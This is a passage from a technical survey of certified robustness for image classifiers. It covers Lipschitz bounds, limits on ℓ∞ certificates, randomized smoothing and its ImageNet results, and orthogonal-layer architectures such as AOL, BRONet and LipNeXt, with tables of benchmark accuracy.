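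Later work weakened the assumption about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) removed isoperimetry and obtained a bound of order √(n/p) for any bounded inputs. This bound lacks the factor √d, so in the example it drops from 12 to 0.2. Peter kept the original rate for inputs whose tails shrink more slowly than isoperimetry requires, but only if a measure of model complexity stays below 61n. That measure is at least about p, so when d is above 61 the result excludes models with nd parameters, which are the ones large enough for a smooth fit. Above 61n, Peter's bound is weaker, and he proved that some input distributions do allow smoother fits there.

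### Why ℓ∞ certificates are harder

Most of the certificates above are for ℓ2 distances, and they give weak guarantees when converted to ℓ∞. The radius of 0.14 in the LiST experiments covers a change of about 0.65/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image, which is less than one brightness step. The usual ℓ∞ test allows each value to change by up to 8/255, which can add up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.74.

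A designer can instead limit the ℓ∞ constant directly by keeping the sum of absolute weights in every row of each weight matrix at or below 1. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved that such networks fail on very simple tasks if their activations act on one coordinate at a time.

Logical OR takes d bits and gives the label 1 if any bit is 1. Any two different inputs are at an ℓ∞ distance of 1, so a certified radius of 1/2 is possible. Switching on one bit alone, starting from the all-zeros input, changes a first-layer unit by the absolute value of that bit's weight, and over all d bits these changes add up to at most 1. The activations cannot enlarge the changes, and each later layer takes sums with a total absolute weight of at most 1, so the d changes in each of the two class scores also add up to at most 1.

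For at least one bit, the two scores together change by no more than 2/d. Switching on this bit must change the prediction, so the margins before and after add up to at most 2/d, and the smaller one is at most 1/d. The certified radius at that input is half the margin, so it is at most 1/(2d). For 784 bits, this limit is about 0.0006 instead of 0.5. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so the example is close to a real task.

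The argument holds for any activation that acts on each coordinate separately and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This includes the absolute value, which does not shrink gradients, so gradient attenuation cannot fully explain the limitation in ℓ∞. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the network also needs operations such as the maximum, which computes OR directly and has an ℓ∞ constant of 1. MaxMin, the pairwise version of GroupSort, can find the maximum of many numbers only by comparing pairs over several layers. For 784 inputs, a MaxMin network of any width with nine layers or fewer has an error of at least 1/4 on some input. Earlier experiments had used at most four layers.

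An ℓ∞-distance network replaces the weighted sum in each unit with

‖x − w‖_∞ + b,

the largest difference between the inputs and the unit's parameters, plus a bias. If every input moves by at most ε, so does the output, and the constant is 1 without any limit on w. Setting every entry of w to −c and b to −c, for a large enough c, gives the maximum of the inputs. Two layers of such units can represent any Boolean function.

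Zhang and colleagues extended this design in SortNet, where each unit sorts its shifted inputs by absolute value and takes a weighted sum. Sorting is slow, so they gave the i-th largest value the weight (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), which lets training avoid the sort. During training, each unit sets each value to zero independently with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest. The i-th largest value is the maximum if it is kept and all larger ones are set to zero, which happens with probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), so the average result equals the weighted sum.

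On MNIST, SortNet reached a certified robust accuracy of 98.1% at ε = 0.1 and 93.4% at ε = 0.3. Interval bound propagation, which bounds the value of every unit in an ordinary network layer by layer, reached 97.3% and 91.8%. On CIFAR-10, SortNet reached 56.9% at ε = 2/255 and 40.4% at 8/255, the usual test radius. The right architecture thus removed the obstacle on MNIST, but most CIFAR-10 images still had no certificate at 8/255.

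### Alternatives to a single constant

A Lipschitz constant bounds the change in a function's output by using its steepest slope at every distance. *Beyond Lipschitz* (Dölz, Multerer and Palma, 2026) gives two examples where this describes the function poorly. On 0 to 1, √x has no finite constant because its slope grows without limit near zero. The constant for tanh(x) is 1, which would allow the output to change by 200 between −100 and 100, but it actually changes by less than 2.

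They use the modulus of continuity, which gives a separate limit for every distance t:

ω(t) = the largest change in the output between any two inputs at most t apart.

A function's modulus of continuity, ω(t), is the most its output can change when its input moves by at most t, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest value of ω(t)/t. If the gap between two classes' scores has modulus ω, the prediction between them stays the same within distance t as long as ω(t) is smaller than the gap. For example, √x has modulus √t. If the gap is √x − 0.2 and x = 0.49, the gap equals 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.25, while the true distance to the boundary is 0.45. A global Lipschitz constant would certify nothing here, because √t/t grows without bound as t approaches 0.

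Computing the modulus of a large network exactly is at least as hard as computing its Lipschitz constant. Dölz and colleagues therefore estimate it from pairs of data points, which needs only the network's inputs and outputs. This estimate can never exceed the true modulus, so it cannot certify a prediction. It also gives no information about small perturbations, because it is zero for any perturbation smaller than the distance between the two closest data points. In CIFAR-10, images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, so comparing them cannot show the effect of a change of 0.031.

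The estimate can still show that an upper bound is invalid. For a small network trained on Californian house prices, the product bound was 134 and ECLipsE gave 4.10, but the slope between two data points was 5.22, so ECLipsE's bound was too low. Dölz and colleagues found the same problem in several other networks. So far they have used their method only on networks that were already trained, and have not tried it on transformers. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) proposes choosing the sampled inputs adaptively, concentrating on regions that look steep. This may find larger changes with fewer samples, but like CLEVER, it can still miss the steepest point.

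## Smoothing any classifier with random noise, from 2019

Most of the bounds so far come from a network's weights, so they depend on its layers being simple or restricted. Randomized smoothing leaves the network as it is. It makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on them and returns the most common class. The share of copies assigned to each class changes slowly as the input moves, even if the network's own output changes sharply, because two nearby inputs produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies.

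Lecuyer and colleagues used this technique to certify an ImageNet classifier for the first time, and Bai Li and colleagues proved a larger radius in 2018. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

### A Lipschitz function from any classifier

Let f be the original network, or base classifier, and let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The smoothed score of class c is the probability that f returns c on a noisy copy:

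p_c(x) = P( f(x + ε) = c ).

The smoothed classifier g returns the class with the highest score. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that each score has a Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ. They got a much better certificate by rescaling the scores first.

The rescaling uses Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. Salman and colleagues proved that, for any f, Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

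To see why, write the noise as σX and move x a small step in a direction u of length 1. The score then changes at the rate

(1/σ) · E[ 1{f(x + σX) = c} · (X·u) ],

where 1{…} is 1 if f returns c and 0 otherwise. Suppose the score has a given value p. The rate is largest if f returns c for exactly those noise vectors that have the largest X·u, which means that a flat boundary at right angles to u separates c from the other classes. With any other arrangement, swapping some noise vectors for ones with a larger X·u would increase the rate and keep p the same. For the flat boundary, the expectation equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the bell curve. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the two factors cancel and leave 1/σ.

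### The radius

Let A be the winning class and B the runner-up. A perturbation δ can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. B cannot catch up as long as the two movements together are smaller than the gap, so the prediction is safe for

‖δ‖₂ < R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. The factor is 2 instead of √2 because 1/σ bounds the Lipschitz constant of each rescaled score separately, so one score can fall at that rate while the other rises at the same rate.

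For σ = 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the rescaled scores are 2.326 and −2.326, and the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. Without the rescaling, the Lipschitz constant 0.8/σ would give a radius of only 0.31. As p_A approaches 1, R grows without limit, while the radius from the unscaled scores never exceeds 0.63σ.

The formula is exact for linear classifiers with two classes. Suppose the input is a single number and f returns A whenever x is positive. Then p_A = Φ(x/σ), and the radius is x, the distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than R, some classifier with a flat boundary has the same vote shares at x and changes its prediction under that perturbation.

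### No conditions on the network

The theorem places no conditions on the architecture of f. The function only has to be measurable, so that the probabilities are defined, and any practical classifier is. It may be discontinuous or have no known Lipschitz constant. For example, the theorem applies to the rounding staircase that Goodfellow used against CLEVER, which has no finite Lipschitz constant and no useful gradient, because smoothing uses neither. It also applies to a network that sends different inputs through different sub-networks.

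The certificate applies to g, however. The base network on its own remains as easy to fool as before.

### Counting votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate A.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for A.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
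4. If the bound is above ½, return A with the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The last step assumes the worst case, in which the runner-up has all the remaining probability. For each input, the chance of returning a radius within which g's prediction can change is at most 0.1%.

For the same share of votes, more copies give a larger certified radius. If A gets 99% of 100,000 votes in the example above, the radius is about 1.14, close to the ideal 1.16. With 99% of 1,000 votes, it is about 0.99. Even a unanimous vote cannot prove that p_A is 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies or 3.2σ with 10,000.

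Certifying one ImageNet photograph with a ResNet-50 as the base classifier took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of the images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can also make the program abstain often, even inside the certified radius, by pushing the vote close to a tie. In 2026, Brau and colleagues still list the computation and the probabilistic guarantee as the two main obstacles to using the method.

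The simplified formula gives all the remaining probability to the runner-up, so it certifies a smaller radius than necessary when the votes are spread over many classes. If A has 40% of the votes and B has 10%, the simplified formula certifies nothing, while the full one gives a radius of about 0.51σ. The full formula needs an upper bound for every rival, and the usual correction splits the 0.1% risk over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which makes each bound looser. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, pool the rare classes so only three to five bounds share the risk. They also give a counterexample to an earlier shortcut that split the risk in two regardless of the number of classes.

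### Noise, accuracy and ℓ∞

A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more of the image. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of 194, over a hundred times the radii it certifies. Ordinary networks aren't trained on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. Accuracy on unperturbed ImageNet images was still only 67% for σ = 0.25, 57% for σ = 0.5 and 44% for σ = 1.

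Higher resolution helps in ℓ2, because a large image stays recognisable under more noise per pixel than a small one, but the ℓ∞ certificates remain small. An ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d for d inputs, and Cohen and colleagues' tightness result shows that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger one. For an ImageNet photograph, √d is 388. Salman and colleagues certified 38.2% of the images at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, which required an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. The usual test radius on CIFAR-10, 8/255, would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2 on ImageNet, more than three times what a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies can certify with σ = 1.

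On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of the images at a radius of 2/255, about 11 percentage points more than SortNet. But at 8/255, their best models certified about 25%, about 15 points less than SortNet. SortNet also has the advantage of a deterministic guarantee.

### ImageNet results from 2019 to 2022

Salman and colleagues improved the base classifier by training it on adversarial examples. They searched for perturbations that make the network's average prediction over several noisy copies of the input wrong, because the certificate applies to that average. Training on perturbations that fool the base network on its own led to smaller certified radii.

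A second approach removes the noise before classification. Denoised smoothing, from 2020, puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and uses the pair as the base classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove Gaussian noise, as the denoiser. They chose the diffusion step whose ratio of noise to image matched σ, ran the denoiser once at that step and passed the result to a classifier, without training either network further.

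The table gives certified robust accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, at four ℓ2 radii.

| Base classifier | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images (2019) | 49 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Adversarially trained for smoothing (2019) | 56 | 38 | 28 | 20 |
| Diffusion denoiser and ordinary classifier (2022) | 71.1 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

Each figure is for the noise level that worked best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 as the best level for radius 2. This must be an error, because even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 1.9 at that level. The 44% clean accuracy that Carlini and colleagues quote for the same result suggests that the level was σ = 1.

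The denoiser helped most at small radii. Part of its advantage comes from the pretrained networks, which were trained on more data than the 2019 models. At radius 3 it did worse than adversarial training, probably because heavy noise hides too much of the input for the denoiser to recover.

Diffusion models normally generate images in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better on images denoised in a single step. They suggest that each further step adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also attributes extra variance to additional denoising steps. However, a single-step denoiser can misjudge the noise, especially when σ is large. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to tolerate these errors. On MNIST, this raised certified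 robust accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

### Cheaper predictions and adaptive noise in 2025

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, merged denoising and classification into one network that needs a single pass per noisy copy. On ImageNet they report higher certified robust accuracy than diffusion-based methods at every radius, by 5.3% on average and up to 11.6% at larger radii. Their model also took about 85 times less computation to run, on average.

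Other researchers tried to choose σ separately for each image. The proof above does not directly cover this, because it assumes the votes at x and x + δ use the same noise. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved that σ may vary between inputs if it stays constant within the certified radius. Their proof follows the Lipschitz argument of Salman and colleagues, and they checked it in the proof language Lean.

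To meet this condition, they smooth a second classifier, whose classes are the permitted noise levels. This classifier picks σ for the image and certifies a radius within which that choice cannot change. The main classifier then certifies its prediction with the chosen σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities add. On CIFAR-10, certifying an image took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1.

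The next table compares this method's ImageNet results with those from two fixed noise levels and from Multiscale, an earlier adaptive method by Jeong and Shin. All start from a diffusion denoiser, but only the two adaptive methods include further training.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed, σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
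| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, no radius can exceed 1.6, which explains the zero in the last column. Dual smoothing avoids that cut-off and loses only a few points at smaller radii. It is not the best method in any column, but its advantage is that one classifier covers the whole range. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, put the largest radii that smoothing certifies at about 3, compared with about 0.5 for deterministic Lipschitz methods.

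### Smoothing a network with a known constant

If the base network already has a small Lipschitz constant, smoothing can reduce it further. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, average scores between 0 and 1 instead of counting votes. If a score has constant L before smoothing, its constant afterwards is at most

L · erf( 1 / (2√2 · L · σ) ),

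where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. This never exceeds L, nor 1/(√(2π) · σ), which is half of Salman and colleagues' bound for unscaled scores. The gain is largest when those two limits are equal. The combined bound is then 21% below either of them, and the radius about 26% larger.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network whose Lipschitz constant was at most 5. At radius 0.25, certified robust accuracy was 27.2% from the network's own constant, 28.2% from smoothing and 39.1% from the combined bound. At 0.5, the figures were 9.2%, 0% and 13.5%. The smoothing baseline used the unscaled scores, so the test does not show that the combined bound beats Cohen and colleagues' radius. The combined bound was also slower, taking 0.9 seconds per image compared with 0.004 for the deterministic certificate.

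A small Lipschitz constant L also makes the estimate more precise, because the variance of a score under the noise is at most σ²L². With σ = 0.5 and L = 0.2, this bound is 0.01, while a yes-or-no vote can have a variance of 0.25. Counting votes loses this advantage because it rounds every score to 0 or 1. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues therefore adjust how sharply the scores favour the top class, and use a confidence bound that tightens as the observed variance falls. These changes raised the certified robust accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' diffusion method on ImageNet from 51.6% to 53.9% at radius 1 and from 25.5% to 27.4% at radius 2, without any limit on the network's Lipschitz constant.

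For most networks, no useful value of L is available. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues estimated local constants by gradient ascent and compared them with the product bound. For an ordinary ResNet-110, the estimate was 235 and the product bound was 23 billion. Training with noise of σ = 1 lowered the estimate to 3.8 but raised the product bound to 132 billion. Noise training seems to make a network much smoother around the data without improving the bound computed from its weights. Using the local estimates in the radius formula brought the certified accuracy closer to the accuracy measured under attack. Because an estimate can be too low, Delattre and colleagues present these radii as an approximation, not a guarantee.

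## Scaling certified networks to ImageNet, 2022 to 2026

Randomized smoothing produced certificates for ImageNet in 2019, but certificates from networks with a known Lipschitz constant came later. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, still called smoothing the only certified defence on ImageNet. Over the next five years, researchers found better losses, more training data and layers that need less computation. The largest certified networks grew to two billion parameters, though the radii they certify are still very small.

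### How small the standard radii are

Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report certified robust accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so a change of size 36/255 spread evenly over all of them moves each by 36/√3,072, or about 0.65 grey levels (steps on the 256-level brightness scale). The two larger radii correspond to about 1.3 and 1.9 grey levels per value. An 8-bit image can only change in whole levels, so an attacker limited to a radius of 36/255 could change 1,296 values by one level each, or a single value by 36 levels.

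A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, so a radius of 36/255 comes to 0.09 grey levels per value. Papers on smoothing often use a radius of 1, which comes to 0.66 grey levels per value on such a photograph, about the same as 36/255 on a CIFAR image.

### Why the networks stayed small

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that most certified networks had at most 32 million parameters, and that the gains from larger ones soon levelled off. One reason was that orthogonal layers took a lot of computation, with iterations, matrix inverses or Fourier transforms at every training step.

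Methods that need less computation, such as spectral normalisation, lost too much of the signal because each layer could shrink its input in most directions. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, note that the gradients used in training shrink in the same way.

The networks also underfitted. According to *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), fitting the training data generally seemed harder for them than generalising to new data. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2024), Hu, Leino and colleagues noted that training for robustness needs more capacity than ordinary training, yet designers had trouble adding capacity under a Lipschitz limit.

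### AOL: rescaling the columns

Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer replaces orthogonalisation with one rescaling. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix P, and the layer uses W = PD, where D is diagonal with entries

D_ii = ( Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij )^(−1/2).

Each entry of PᵀP is the dot product of two columns of P, so the formula shrinks a column more if it is long or overlaps with other columns.

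To see that the layer is 1-Lipschitz, take any vector v of length 1, and write w = Dv and M = PᵀP. Then

‖PDv‖² = Σ_i Σ_j M_ij w_i w_j ≤ Σ_i Σ_j |M_ij| · (w_i² + w_j²)/2 = Σ_i ( Σ_j |M_ij| ) w_i².

The inequality holds because 2ab is at most a² + b², and the last step holds because M is symmetric. The definition of D gives w_i² = v_i² / Σ_j |M_ij|, so the final sum is Σ_i v_i² = 1.

Suppose P has columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). The rows of PᵀP are (1, 1) and (1, 2), which sum to 2 and 3, so D divides the columns by √2 and √3. The scaled matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.41. If the columns were perpendicular, both singular values would be 1. Training tends to make the columns nearly perpendicular because the network then loses less of the signal. For a convolution, the scaling factors depend only on the kernel, so a larger image does not make them harder to compute.

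### CPL, SLL and Sandwich: putting the activation inside the layer

The convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier and colleagues includes both the activation and a residual connection:

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖₂²) · Wᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b).

The subtracted term is a gradient step on a convex function of x. If the step is short enough, applying it to any two points cannot increase the distance between them.

The ReLU inequality from LipSDP gives a direct proof. Take two inputs that differ by δ, let v = Wδ, and let u be the difference between the ReLU outputs. Each unit satisfies u_i(v_i − u_i) ≥ 0, so u·v is at least ‖u‖². The squared distance between the two outputs of the layer is

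‖δ‖² − (4/‖W‖₂²) · u·v + (4/‖W‖₂⁴) · ‖Wᵀu‖².

Since ‖Wᵀu‖² is at most ‖W‖₂²‖u‖², the last term is at most (4/‖W‖₂²)‖u‖². The middle term subtracts at least that much, so the distance cannot exceed ‖δ‖. For a scalar input with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer is x − 2 · ReLU(x) = −|x|. This is the residual block for which the addition rule gave an overestimated Lipschitz constant of 3.

CPL needs power iteration to estimate ‖W‖₂. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), avoids this by giving each hidden unit its own scaling factor, calculated much as in AOL. Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer, from the same year, places an activation between two matrices that come from one Cayley transform. Any choice of its parameters satisfies the LipSDP conditions, so LipSDP's guarantee holds without the need to solve a semidefinite programme.

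More parameters did not always improve certified robust accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small images, a Sandwich network with 39 million parameters reached 24.7% at a perturbation radius of 36/255, while an SLL network with 1.1 billion reached 23.2%.

### Memory and speed

The original papers used different network sizes and training times, which made these layers hard to compare. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested seven kinds of layer in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, using the same architecture, loss and optimiser for each and training for up to 24 hours on one A100 graphics card. They tried four network sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters.

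One of the seven was LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training). It converts an unrestricted matrix V into V(VᵀV)^(−1/2), whose singular values all equal 1. For a convolution, it does this at each spatial frequency with ten iterations of Newton's method.

The table gives each layer's best certified robust accuracy among the four sizes, in per cent, at 36/255 after 24 hours of training.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Time per training epoch | Extra work per prediction |
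|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 61.5 | 21.0 | Near normal if small | None |
| BCOP | 61.5 | 17.2 | Much longer | None |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 19.5 | Much longer | Fourier transforms |
| LOT | 64.6 | 21.9 | Much longer | Fourier transforms |
| CPL | 65.2 | 20.3 | Slightly longer | A second convolution |
| SLL | 62.8 | 18.8 | Near normal if small | A second convolution |
| Skew orthogonal | 66.3 | 21.2 | About three times normal | Several convolutions |

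Cayley and LOT layers store a matrix for every frequency, so the memory for their weights grows with the area of the image. The largest LOT network did not fit in 80 GB of memory. Prach and colleagues recommended CPL overall, and AOL or BCOP where fast predictions matter most. Layers with a built-in residual connection generally did better than the others. AOL, CPL and SLL layers can shrink their input in some directions, but the experiments showed no sign that this caused vanishing gradients.

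The second-largest network usually did best, because the largest one completed fewer epochs in 24 hours. The best and worst layers differed by only about five points on CIFAR-10, which suggested that something other than the choice of layer was limiting all of them.

### LiResNet and EMMA

LiResNet, from 2023, uses residual blocks with no activation inside. Each block computes x + Wx, which is linear, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of I + W. This can be much smaller than the addition rule's bound of 1 + ‖W‖₂. If W = −0.5 · I, for example, the constant is 0.5 and the bound is 1.5. LiResNet estimates the constants by power iteration and penalises their product during training, rather than forcing each block to be 1-Lipschitz.

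LiResNet was trained with a loss called efficient margin maximisation (EMMA). Like Lipschitz-margin training, EMMA raises the scores of all the wrong classes before computing the cross-entropy, but it adjusts the amounts dynamically. With 98 million parameters, LiResNet classified 47.3% of ImageNet test images correctly and certified 35.3% at a radius of 36/255.

### BRONet: block reflectors and logit annealing

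Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, built orthogonal layers without any iteration. From a tall matrix V with independent columns, they compute

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so P² = P and

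WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P = I.

The layer flips the sign of the part of the vector in the column space of V and leaves the rest unchanged. It only needs to invert VᵀV, which is a small matrix if V has few columns. One such layer can only reflect, so it cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, but several in a row can also produce rotations. For convolutions, the network applies the formula at each frequency.

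Lai and colleagues also changed the loss. They argue that a 1-Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin. Their logit-annealing loss therefore puts less weight on images that already have one. It is

−T · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the softmax probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset from its score and dividing all the scores by T. With β = 2, the factor (1 − p)^β is 0.25 for an image with p = 0.5 and 0.0025 for one with p = 0.95. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy and 0.284 with the new loss.

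The theory behind this loss is less convincing than the results. Lai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the training loss that rises as the network's capacity falls, and bound that capacity by the Lipschitz constant times the average length of the inputs. A CIFAR image with every value at 0.5 has a length of about 28. At that length, a Lipschitz constant of 1 gives a lower limit below zero unless the required margin exceeds 55, so the theorem does not show that real networks run out of capacity.

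LiResNet's certified robust accuracy on ImageNet was 35.3%. A new loss raised it to 36.6%, which was more than half of the total gain. A different downsampling layer then raised it to 37.1%, and block reflectors raised it to 37.6%.

### LipNeXt: keeping the weights orthogonal during training

The earlier orthogonal layers convert an unrestricted matrix into an orthogonal one at every training step. LipNeXt, from January 2026, stores the orthogonal matrix W itself and changes how the optimiser updates it.

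An ordinary gradient step would leave the manifold of orthogonal matrices, the curved surface that they form within the space of all matrices. LipNeXt's optimiser turns the step into a rotation instead. As Brau and colleagues present the method, it takes the gradient G of the loss with respect to W, computes

A = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW),

and updates the weights by

W ← W · exp(−ηA),

where η is the learning rate. A is skew-symmetric, so the exponential is orthogonal. The product of two orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so W stays on the manifold. The exponential is now part of the optimiser, and the network itself only multiplies by W.

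Computing a full matrix exponential at every training step would take too long. Large networks train with small learning rates, around 0.001, so each step is small and the first few terms of the exponential's power series are enough. Hu and colleagues choose the number of terms by the Frobenius norm of the step. They stop at the squared term when the norm is below 0.05, at the cubic term when it is below 0.25, and at the fourth power when it is below 1. For larger steps, they compute the full exponential.

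The truncated series produces a matrix that is not exactly orthogonal. For a rotation in a single plane at the 0.05 threshold, the matrix stretches vectors by a factor of about 1.0000002. After 100,000 such steps in the same plane, the error would be about 2%, and 32 layers with that error could raise the network's Lipschitz constant to about 1.9. To correct this, Hu and colleagues replace W at the end of each epoch with the nearest orthogonal matrix, UVᵀ, which they compute from the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ.

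LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a method that steadies training by regularly averaging the current weights with those from several steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal (the average of I and −I is zero), so LipNeXt instead adds up the recent update matrices, returns to the earlier weights and applies half the total as a rotation. Certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3% without the correction at the end of each epoch, and to 72.4% without Lookahead.

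The printed pseudocode omits the step that makes the update skew-symmetric. A program that followed it literally would not keep W orthogonal between corrections.

### Spatial shifts in place of convolutions

LipNeXt multiplies the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix, which does not combine neighbouring pixels. To combine them, it shifts some channels one pixel up, down, left or right, with wrap-around at the edges. By default, one sixteenth of the channels move in each direction and the other three quarters stay in place. Hu and colleagues avoided attention, which mixes positions in a transformer, because it has no simple Lipschitz bound.

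A theorem motivates this choice. The theorem is that a convolution that treats each channel separately and wraps around at the edges preserves Euclidean length exactly when its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. A convolution with such a kernel only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

A shift preserves length because it only reorders the values. Conversely, a length-preserving kernel must have a dot product of zero with every shifted copy of itself. If a one-dimensional kernel has at least two nonzero entries, with a the first and b the last, a copy can be shifted until its a lines up with the original's b. Only these two entries then overlap, so the dot product is ab, which is not zero, and the kernel does not preserve length.

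This argument needs an image clearly larger than the kernel, a condition the published theorem leaves out. On a row of three pixels, the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) also preserves length. The proof misses this case because it shows that the number of nonzero entries is at least 1 and then treats it as exactly 1. The conclusion is still correct for small kernels on ordinary images.

A LipNeXt block first adds a learned number to each position, so that the network can tell positions apart. This does not affect distances between inputs. The block then computes

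Rᵀ · S(R · x),

where R is an orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels and S performs the shifts. This closely resembles the BCOP building block, which keeps one part of the channel vector in place and takes the rest from the neighbouring position. The block then multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix, adds a bias and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. With half the channels instead, this activation could reproduce MaxMin, because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the absolute value of their difference.

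On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts cut certified robust accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all the channels gave 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where features were.

LipNeXt's design also made large networks practical to train. On eight H100 graphics cards, a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch on ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet network with 86 million. Part of the difference comes from LipNeXt's use of 16-bit arithmetic, which BRONet's Fourier transforms do not support well.

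### Scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The first table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The last two rows include training images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 18M | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CPL | 236M | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| SLL | 236M | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
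| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, small | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, large | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, generated data | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, generated data | 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

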